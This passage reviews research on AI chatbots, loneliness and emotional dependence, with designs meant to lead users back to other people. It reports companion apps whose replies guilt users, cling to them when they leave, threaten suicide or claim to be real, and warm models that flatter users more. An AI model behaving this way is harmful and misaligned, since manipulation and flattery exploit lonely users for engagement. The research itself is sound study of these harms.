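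The researchers varied how participants used the chatbot (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more engaging one) and what they discussed (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as difficulty controlling it.

In the latest version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People fared about the same whether they talked or typed, and whether or not they talked about themselves. ChatGPT may still have affected them, because everyone in the trial used it, and if it had made all nine groups slightly lonelier, comparing the groups wouldn't have revealed this. 404 Media quotes an earlier version, in which some kinds of chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in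 mitigating loneliness", so readers may still come across accounts of a benefit.

A before-and-after comparison also wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused a change. As Guingrich and Graziano note, the earlier version reported that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but without a group that stayed off the chatbot, this could have been a general trend in the population. Kirk and colleagues' British trial also had no group that went without AI.

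People who chose to use ChatGPT more than the trial required had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were assigned to. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it socially.

But the researchers assigned only how people used ChatGPT, and participants chose how much. Suppose Owen and a colleague both join the trial, and the researchers ask each of them to use it for five minutes a day. The colleague stops after five minutes and goes to choir practice. Owen has nowhere to be, so he carries on for an hour. At the end of the month, the heavier user is lonelier and sees fewer people, even if the chatbot has had no effect on either of them. The link between heavy use and loneliness in this trial is therefore as open to reverse causation as it would be in an ordinary survey. To test whether heavy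 use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour a day and others to five minutes.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also avoid the problem by taking AI away from people who already use it. Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student who led the deactivation experiment, said in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that many earlier experiments had looked at what happens when people start using AI. By 2026 assistants were so common that she and her colleagues wanted to know the effects of sustained use. Economists had already run similar experiments with Facebook.

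*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from a phone or another computer.

The control group took a one-day break from AI, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess. People who gave up nothing would have known straight away which group they were in. The one-day break also means that the results compare a long break with a very short one, which in practice is close to comparing no AI with ordinary use.

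Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI. On a bell curve, that makes the average person in that group less lonely than about 54% of the control group. They also reported more frequent in-person contact (an effect of 0.18) and a little more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people than the control group did, and the gap widened over the fortnight.

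The evidence that people spent more time socialising is less clear. Averaged over the whole break, the increase could have been due to chance, although it grew significantly from day to day. The break had no detectable effect on people's mood or general well-being.

These participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. This makes the result interesting for the displacement hypothesis, which people usually discuss as if the chatbot had to serve as a friend. If Owen takes his centrifuge question to ChatGPT instead of the person at the next bench, he loses a conversation even though he wasn't looking for a companion.

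Only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people during the break for something participants would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. A larger share (18.8%) described seeking more interaction in general, and others mentioned having more free time or feeling more present in conversations. In all, 41.5% described some improvement in their social lives, and about as many noticed little or no change.

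People without AI socialised more, and their working hours hardly differed from the control group's. This counts against the opposite prediction, that AI leaves people more time for friends by helping them finish their work sooner. If that were happening on a large scale, people without AI should have worked longer hours and socialised less. They may have got less done in the hours they worked, but the surveys of working time wouldn't show that.

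Other parts of the data fit displacement less well. The people who used ChatGPT most each day did not benefit most from stopping, although they should have if it were mainly taking up time they would have spent with others. The benefit was larger among people who had had an account for longer. The researchers think this may reflect how deeply AI had become part of their routines, but people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

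Two weeks after the break ended, the group that had given up AI was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. These people also said they were using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. If their use had largely returned to normal, something other than reduced use would have to explain the continuing benefit. They might have revived friendships during the break and kept them up, or they might have come to see themselves as more sociable and answered accordingly.

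Participants' expectations could also have biased the main result. Loneliness and socialising were both self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, so those who expected a break from technology to help may have reported benefits for that reason. More people also dropped out of the control group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably because the control group had only $5.71 at stake, while the two-week group had an $80 bonus. The researchers accounted for the uneven dropout in their analysis and got similar estimates.

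They also designed the study to detect an effect of 0.30, three times the size of the one they found. An effect that small can reach statistical significance partly through luck, so another team may well find a smaller effect or none. Still, the results on several measures of contact were consistent with the loneliness result, which is harder to explain by luck alone. The trial is the best experimental evidence so far that AI use displaces some human contact, and the estimated increase in loneliness is small.

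### Why the results differ

De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot eases loneliness as well as a person does, and Li and colleagues found that it doesn't. Both findings can be right because the human partners differed. In the first study, the human was an anonymous stranger who left after 15 minutes, and the researchers measured loneliness immediately, so neither partner could offer more than a short, pleasant conversation. In the second, the human was a student at the same university who was still there on day 15 and had had time to become an acquaintance.

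The null result in the Replika trial and the positive result in the deactivation trial also conflict less than they seem to. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations with a single comparison. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial had fewer than 80 per group. The deactivation study was larger and gained precision by surveying the same people repeatedly, but it still had too few people to reliably detect an effect as small as the one it found.

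The effect of giving up a chatbot also can't simply be reversed to predict what happens to a new user. Ten minutes of Replika a day probably won't make anyone cancel plans with other people, and three weeks may be too short for new habits to replace old ones. But someone who loses ChatGPT after relying on it for two years has to find help elsewhere right away, often from a person.

None of these trials recruited people because they were lonely or already relied on a companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano did look separately at 31 Replika users with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem or more loneliness. These users reported no greater impact on their social lives than the others did, but 31 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The deactivation study excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to leave out the most attached users. For someone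 whose main confidant is a chatbot, two weeks without it might be lonely, at least at first.

### A chatbot that sends people to others

None of these trials tested a chatbot designed to get its users to talk to other people and then need it less. All the chatbots were either ordinary products or companions built to keep a conversation going. The instructions for the first version of Jessie described it as able to "talk nonstop for hours". Sam's instructions told it to be a supportive friend who would help a student settle into university, and to listen and show empathy. The deactivation study recommends that AI assistants actively support human interaction, but it tested having no assistant at all.

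The British Columbia trial would be a good place to start because it needs only one more group. Those students would use a version of Sam that spends the first few days helping them decide whom to write to and what to say, then checks whether they wrote and gradually steps back. Comparing them with the original Sam group would show whether the design helped, and comparing them with the paired students would show how far it still fell short of an introduction. But the paired students had a large head start, because the researchers had found each of them a partner, introduced the two in person and told both to write every day. A chatbot helping Owen would have to begin with someone who doesn't know he hopes to talk to them.

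## How does dependence on a chatbot form, and which design features feed it?

A chatbot designed as a bridge to human relationships has to leave its user needing it less. Emotional dependence is the opposite outcome, in which the user feels a need for the chatbot and is distressed at losing it or struggles to cut down.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually rise and fall together, but sometimes a person keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less. Owen might find his chatbot delightful in the first week and a bit dull by the fourth, yet be more upset than before when he can't reach it. Kirk and colleagues designed their British trials to find out whether a warm chatbot has this effect on ordinary people.

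### Setting a chatbot's warmth

The researchers needed versions of one model that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour but were otherwise as similar as possible. Users can easily override written instructions to be warm or cold. In simulated conversations, requests to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool shifted chatbots given such instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

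Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers trained on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of this list to the activations:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

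When λ (lambda) is +1, the model's replies are very warm and personal. At −1 they are cold and formal, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. The researchers could therefore raise warmth in even steps. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking at higher settings and still made sense.

Each participant in the main trial had a chatbot set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1 for all four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic and the chatbot's memory. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy. Half the chatbots could draw on summaries of earlier conversations with the participant, and the rest started afresh each day.

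### Less appealing but harder to leave

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold versions (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the warm versions led by only 4 points, because their ratings had fallen slightly, by about three points over the month, while the cold versions' ratings had risen. Participants never rated the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones.

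Wanting, measured by weekly ratings of how sad people felt when their conversations ended, followed a different pattern. The warm groups averaged 6 points higher than the cold groups. Sadness rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. The approaching loss wouldn't explain why the warm groups were sadder than the cold ones, but it makes the rise weak evidence of growing attachment.

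The participants' stated plans are more convincing evidence. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version of the chatbot rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship almost 6 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could finish straight away or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did the latter. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those in a separate trial where people had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the trials. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

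Friends may miss each other more as the novelty fades because they have come to understand each other. In this study, participants felt more understood by warm chatbots, but that feeling declined over the month in every group, and it declined faster with the warmer versions.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, below the warmest setting. The researchers suggest that beyond that point, more emotional display and more claims of lived experience put people off. Among the existing models they had scored for warmth, the median 2025 release corresponded to a setting of about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already more than halfway from the trial's default setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

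People felt a little better right after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups showed no detectable difference in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. Warmth made people want the chatbot more without leaving them better or worse off than a cold chatbot did. This is quite different from severe addiction, in which people carry on despite serious harm.

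### Number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at endings rose | Sadness at endings fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependence. To show how much warmth added to this risk, they used the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

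number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used warm chatbots than among those who used cold ones, or one additional case for every 23 people. The reported odds imply rates of roughly 25% and 21%. The difference was the same for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It rose to about 9 points, or one additional case for every 11 people, when people who had both warmth and emotional conversations were compared with people who had neither.

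"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. Someone whose liking slipped from 70 to 68 while their sadness rose from 30 to 35 would count, even if they had no trouble stopping. Warm chatbots also started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall as the novelty wore off. The figures are better read as an early sign that warmth and personal talk add to each other's effects than as an estimate of how many users will become dependent.

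### When the chatbot always agrees

In these trials, the warmer model was also more agreeable. The steered model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth may therefore have come from the model agreeing with users.

Ibrahim and colleagues separated tone from affirmation in five studies of people seeking advice about their own lives. The affirming AI supported the user's views and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, but both had the same instructions on tone and style.

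The first study asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people talked to one of the two AIs. The affirming AI was no more informative than the other, but people who talked to it reported getting more understanding and validation (effects of 0.54 and 0.73), which people in the first study had mainly wanted from friends and family.

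In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the AIs about a problem, then thought about discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the affirming AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Both effects are small, but a chatbot designed as a bridge to human relationships needs to do the opposite. If Owen falls out with a friend and talks it over with an affirming chatbot, he may feel slightly less need to ring the friend and expect the call to be slightly harder.

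The fourth study split 1,364 Americans into four groups for three weeks: an affirming AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Each participant in the AI groups had 12 conversations. On the usual seven-point scale, the affirming group was less satisfied with its real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70, an effect of 0.20), but it spent about as much time with other people.

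The neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the affirming group the gap was only 0.13. The affirming group didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that easy understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In their statistical model, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The researchers didn't randomly assign the gap, though, so people who were already disappointed in their friends may have rated the AI more generously.

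Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The conversations covered situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and affirmation probably matters more there than in small talk. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming AI did not make users blame the other person more, which rules out one simple explanation.

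Letting users pick a style may not solve the problem. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Replies to a goodbye

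Warmth and affirmation work throughout a conversation, but other tactics appear only when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having software play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app.

In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

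The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After the companion replied, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
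| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity helped explain why hinting at one more thing worked, and anger helped explain the extra messages across all five tactics. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One offered to come back after eight that evening.

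A person who stays in a conversation without enjoying it resembles someone who still wants something they no longer like, but staying a minute or so longer isn't dependence. In a follow-up experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need a bond. Nobody has tested whether months of such replies make people more attached or just more irritated.

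Some of these tactics may irritate users enough to drive them away. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, those that claimed the chatbot needed the user or described it grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to stop using the app. Replies that hinted at one more thing didn't have this effect, although they had kept people chatting longest.

### Companions with needs of their own

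Telling a user that a character needs them can also feed dependence over months, by making the user feel responsible for the character. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats.

One woman said good morning to her companion each day and then had to reassure it repeatedly that she loved it. When a man mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A bridge design is meant to lead to that outcome, but the reply presented it as a way of hurting the companion.

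Other messages were kinder but also drew users back to the chatbot. When one participant told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her but added, "until then, you always have me." She later had second thoughts about deleting the app after their farewell conversation.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, for the product's benefit and at the user's expense. Their interviews show that companions produce these messages and that some users feel obliged to respond, but they can't show how common this is or whether a company intended it. In the most disturbing case, a character threatened suicide when the user tried to break up with it, but another user had based that character on someone from a book who had a mental illness. The threat might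 have come from the persona, the underlying model or a deliberate attempt to keep users, and the cause matters for preventing similar threats.

Similar feelings appear in posts that seem to come from teenagers. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. One person knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. A reminder that they were talking to software might not have helped this person.

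### Reliance and overreliance

Not every sign of attachment is a problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotional reliance" to mean turning to an AI for emotional support, and "overreliance" to mean reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. The paper separates how a person relies on a chatbot from whether harm follows, and its taxonomy lists 14 behaviours and 35 kinds of harm.

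They applied it to 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, leaving out pure role-play histories. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories.

The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes mild behaviours. Treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking a character about its life as a spy, appeared in the most histories. Telling it about one's private life was the most frequent behaviour. Users said they didn't need to talk to others in only five histories, and one history showed a compulsive return to the chatbot. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few people's chats, with five histories containing 61% of all the messages that showed any of them.

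These rarer signs may be undercounted, since a chat history records only what people type to the chatbot, and someone who has stopped answering friends' calls may never mention it. The link between overreliance and harm also results partly from the taxonomy, which lists "dependency" and "attachment" as harms. Still, the distinction is useful for a bridge design. Telling a chatbot about his day is not reason enough to intervene with Owen, but there is more cause for concern if he also lets it decide whether he should be angry with a friend and says nobody else understands him.

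In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one person described using a chatbot almost daily while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when the site was unavailable. But some had used chatbots as a bridge to human relationships. One practised romantic conversations with an AI and then had the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and used software to estimate which posters were teenagers, so we can't tell from the posts how common either outcome is.

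Giving a chatbot a helpful role, such as coach, doesn't necessarily prevent dependence. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the roles chatbots played in 8,207 interactions described on Reddit. Chatbots acting as romantic partners were associated with strong attachment, but disruption to daily life was more often associated with coaches and guardians. People may turn to a coach because their lives are already in trouble, which could explain the result. Even so, developers can't assume that a chatbot is safe just because it acts as a coach.

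### Does one good conversation lead to another?

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependence can begin without anyone looking for company. Suppose Owen asks an assistant to help him write a tense email to his supervisor and mentions that he is dreading the reply. The assistant's answer comforts him more than he expected, so he thinks better of AI as a source of support and turns to it sooner next time. His friends then get fewer chances to help. This is path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices more likely and others harder.

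Their main evidence comes from the trial by MIT and OpenAI. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT for 28 days, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, while preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, neither preference changed much. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, personal conversation probably caused the difference.

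Other studies found similar effects. In the British trials, emotional conversations raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it.

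There is therefore fairly good support for the first part of the argument, that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. The evidence is weaker for the second part, that they then turn to other people less and find it hard to go back. People's stated preferences changed in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much they socialised. The affirming AI didn't reduce time with others either. Most people assigned to Replika in the Princeton trial stopped using it afterwards, and people who gave up AI for two weeks reported more contact with others, so at least some users can go back.

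It is also unclear whether good experiences keep people coming back. In the British trials, people found the warm chatbots less engaging and felt less understood by them as the month went on, yet at the end they were still more interested in AI companionship than people who had used cold chatbots were. This fits the idea that people can keep wanting something they like less better than the idea that a series of pleasant surprises draws them back. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that people felt more understood over three weeks. The trials used different models and topics, so either pattern could be typical of particular products.

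Path dependence could also help a bridge design. Shi and colleagues point out that someone who confides in a coworker and gets a warm response is more likely to confide in that coworker again. If a chatbot helped Owen have one good conversation at the staff table early on, he might return through the same process.

### Warmth, affirmation, memory and topic

The trials support setting a chatbot's warmth below the level users find most appealing. A cooler chatbot was just as helpful and no worse for people's health, and users came to like it more over time. But among people who said goodbye to a chatbot at the coldest setting, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Someone as anxious as Owen might also give up on a cold practice partner before learning anything.

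Affirmation is easier to give up, because a chatbot can stay friendly without endorsing everything the user says. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI did this, and its users were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the affirming AI. But most people preferred the affirming AI after trying both, so a developer who relies on first impressions will tend to choose the wrong one.

Memory seems to matter less than people expect. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit what chatbots remember from emotional conversations, arguing that memory speeds up attachment. In the British trials, though, memory mostly had no detectable effect. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but did not change how much people liked the chatbot or improve their health. Participants did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one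 and 33 when it didn't. Warm chatbots also seemed to participants to remember more, even when they had no memory.

Four weeks of short conversations may not create enough shared history for anyone to treasure. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) found that nearly all the emotionally attached users it interviewed were strongly distressed at the thought of losing their shared memories. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more was a pet's. Memory might do little to start an attachment but make a long one more painful to lose. New users would lose little if memory were limited from the start, but deleting it later could hurt the most attached users.

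The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they used its information or advice. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while warmth raised it by 2.7. The gap between topics grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People who had emotional conversations also finished with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

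A companion chatbot can hardly refuse to discuss its user's feelings, but a practice tool can keep to the task. If Owen wants to rehearse asking a colleague about her weekend, the tool can play the colleague, comment on his questions and stop there, without inviting him to spend the evening talking about his loneliness.

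## How can a chatbot reduce reliance on itself and lead users to other people?

A developer who wants users to need a chatbot less can design it to give less help as they improve, limit how long they use it, point them towards particular people, or bring the relationship to a planned end. Researchers have tested few of these methods to find out whether they lead users to see more of other people, so much of the evidence for them comes from teaching, therapy and ordinary chatbot use.

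### Fading by calendar or by performance

The simplest way to withdraw help is on fixed dates. Owen's chatbot could suggest wording for two weeks, give hints for two more, comment afterwards for another two and then stop. He would know from the first day when the help would end, and nothing he told the chatbot could delay it. But the schedule would be the same whether someone needed three days or three months.

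Withdrawing help as the user improves avoids this problem but requires a way to measure improvement. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, describe how tutoring software could do this. The software first corrects a mistake outright, later hints at it and finally leaves the student to find it, moving on according to the student's speed and accuracy on past tasks. They warn that too much help can leave students unable to work alone. Their recommendations draw on education research, but they did not test them on learners. Improvement is also harder for Owen's chatbot to measure, because it cannot see what happens in the canteen, whereas tutoring software can detect a misplaced minus sign.

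A performance rule for Owen therefore has to count events outside the app. In this invented example, he plans to have three conversations a week with people at work, and the chatbot helps him in three stages.

| Stage | Help with each planned conversation | Chatbot sessions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested wording beforehand | 5 |
| 2 | A hint beforehand, such as "ask about something she mentioned last week" | 3 |
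| 3 | Feedback afterwards only | 1 |

Owen moves to the next kind of help once he has used the current kind to start at least five of his last six planned conversations. Rehearsals with the chatbot don't count. If he starts no conversations in a week, he gets the previous kind of help again for one week, but the number of sessions stays the same.

| Week | Help | Sessions | Conversations started (of 3) |
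|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested wording | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Suggested wording | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Hints | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Hints | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Suggested wording | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Hints | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Hints | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | Feedback afterwards | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Feedback afterwards | 1 | 3 |

Near the end of week 3, Owen asks a colleague about her holiday and she gives a one-word answer. He spends week 4 eating in his car. He starts again with the suggested wording and finishes after nine weeks and 27 sessions. A fixed schedule of two weeks per stage would have taken six weeks and 18 sessions, but it would have cut him to one session a week and no help beforehand, right after a week when he had approached nobody.

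After a setback, the rule restores help but not sessions, because otherwise a bad week would give Owen more time with the chatbot. It counts the conversations he starts, whether or not they go well, since he can't control his colleague's mood. Counting only pleasant chats would push him towards the friendliest person. The drawback is that a mumbled "morning" counts, so a developer might require that the six conversations involve at least three different people.

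All of this depends on what Owen tells the chatbot. Woollaston and colleagues warn that students often learn to game automated checks with superficial answers. Owen could similarly invent conversations so that the chatbot stops asking about them. He could also hide real ones, because he enjoys the chatbot's company and would lose it if he succeeded.

Woollaston and colleagues suggest that software should detect rapid or shallow answers and ask for an explanation. Asking Owen what the colleague said would catch a lazy answer but not a determined liar, and checking his account against his phone's location or microphone would be very intrusive. Giving him less reason to lie may work better. The chatbot could drop streaks and prizes for reported conversations and let him keep a weekly session for a while if he wants one.

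Users can also mislead a chatbot by honestly misjudging their own progress. Trainees who practised on CARE without feedback became more confident while their empathy fell. A chatbot that reduced its help as confidence rose would have withdrawn it from people who were getting worse, so it is safer for the chatbot to ask Owen whether he spoke to his colleague than to ask how well he did.

A performance rule also needs a time limit, since someone who never meets the target would otherwise keep using the chatbot indefinitely. Owen's rule could include a review after twelve weeks. Woollaston and colleagues want tutoring software to pause and hand over to a teacher when a student stays stuck or becomes too frustrated. Owen's chatbot might hand him over to a therapist, though a consumer app may have nobody to refer him to.

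### Caps, breaks and reminders

A cap takes effect when the user reaches a set number of minutes or messages. The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI. In an exploratory analysis, changes after one week in how much people socialised and how satisfied they were with it statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness.

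But a cap is much weaker than a ban. Someone limited to 30 minutes a day can still ask ChatGPT a question they would otherwise have asked a colleague. The heaviest daily users also didn't benefit most from the break, so minutes may be the wrong thing to limit. And a company that caps its own app can't stop people from opening another.

Some usage caps encourage people to pay for more use. If users can pay to remove a cap, it limits only those who can't or won't pay. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she would have to win him back. The extra messages used up her free daily allowance, so she had to pay to continue.

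Break prompts suggest stopping after a certain time, perhaps an hour. In a companion app, they have to compete with the character. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that kept ending replies with another question. When one man said he felt better, his companion asked him to describe the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. A polite break prompt is unlikely to have much effect during such an exchange.

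To remove the pressure on users, Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let them leave, stop adding a question to every reply, and match their level of intimacy instead of raising it. An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports letting users leave, since people left soonest after a neutral farewell. However, they may have gone straight to another app.

New York and California now require reminders that tell users they are talking to software. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that such reminders will protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for company. These people become attached even though they know it is software. Many confide in it because it won't judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment.

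Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could make isolated people feel more alone. They worry most that someone at risk of suicide might respond to a reminder by wanting to join the chatbot in its reality, a wish one young person expressed in a final message.

The claim about attachment is the weaker one. If users already know the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. The risk of distress is more plausible, because people can know a sad fact and still be hurt when someone brings it up. Neither claim comes from a trial of reminders.

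Some users are also less certain than the argument assumes. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that insisted it truly existed, and another concluded that hers probably did love her. Developers could stop chatbots from making such claims, which would address the false belief without interrupting a distressed person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations and want research on when to send them.

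### Introductions, shared chats and family calls

A chatbot can also suggest contacting someone when the user mentions a good reason to. If Owen says that his sister has started a new job, it can suggest that he ring her that evening, then ask him the next day whether he did. This applies the homework step of social skills training to a specific person in his life.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) includes mock-ups of app screens that direct users to other people. One suggests contacting a friend the user hasn't spoken to for a while, and the next opens a message for the user to write. This makes it easy to act on the suggestion at once, but it also keeps the chatbot involved in the friendship. Users who won't text anyone until the chatbot has approved their wording could easily keep seeking its approval on this screen.

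The chatbot can also weaken its own encouragement to meet people by offering itself as company. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was worried about being single at college. Her companion assured her that she would meet lots of people, then added, "and you have me." She said this made the companion seem less like a tool and more like a person.

Prompts to contact someone are little use to a person who has nobody to contact. The researchers in the University of British Columbia trial solved this by pairing each student with another student. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 33% of participants kept in touch with their human partner after the experiment, while 14% kept chatting with Sam, the chatbot. Fisher points out that few schools, employers or neighbourhoods arrange anything similar.

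A chatbot could make such introductions when two people at the same hospital or university both say they want to meet someone and agree to be paired. An employer or university could probably run this better than a companion app, because its members already share a place and its staff can deal with complaints. An app that paired strangers would take on the problems of a dating site, including harassment and lies about age. Even a well-run scheme would expose Owen to real rejection if his partner didn't reply. The Canadian trial supports introductions made by researchers, but software might not get people to turn up as reliably.

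A chatbot can also join a conversation between two people. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides people who are close through sharing memories in a text chat. The users press a button when they want its next message, which gives them some control over how much it intervenes. In a study of 48 people, researchers compared Remini with a simpler chatbot that only suggested memories to talk about. Mood and feelings of closeness improved with both, but more with Remini, whose users also found their partners more responsive.

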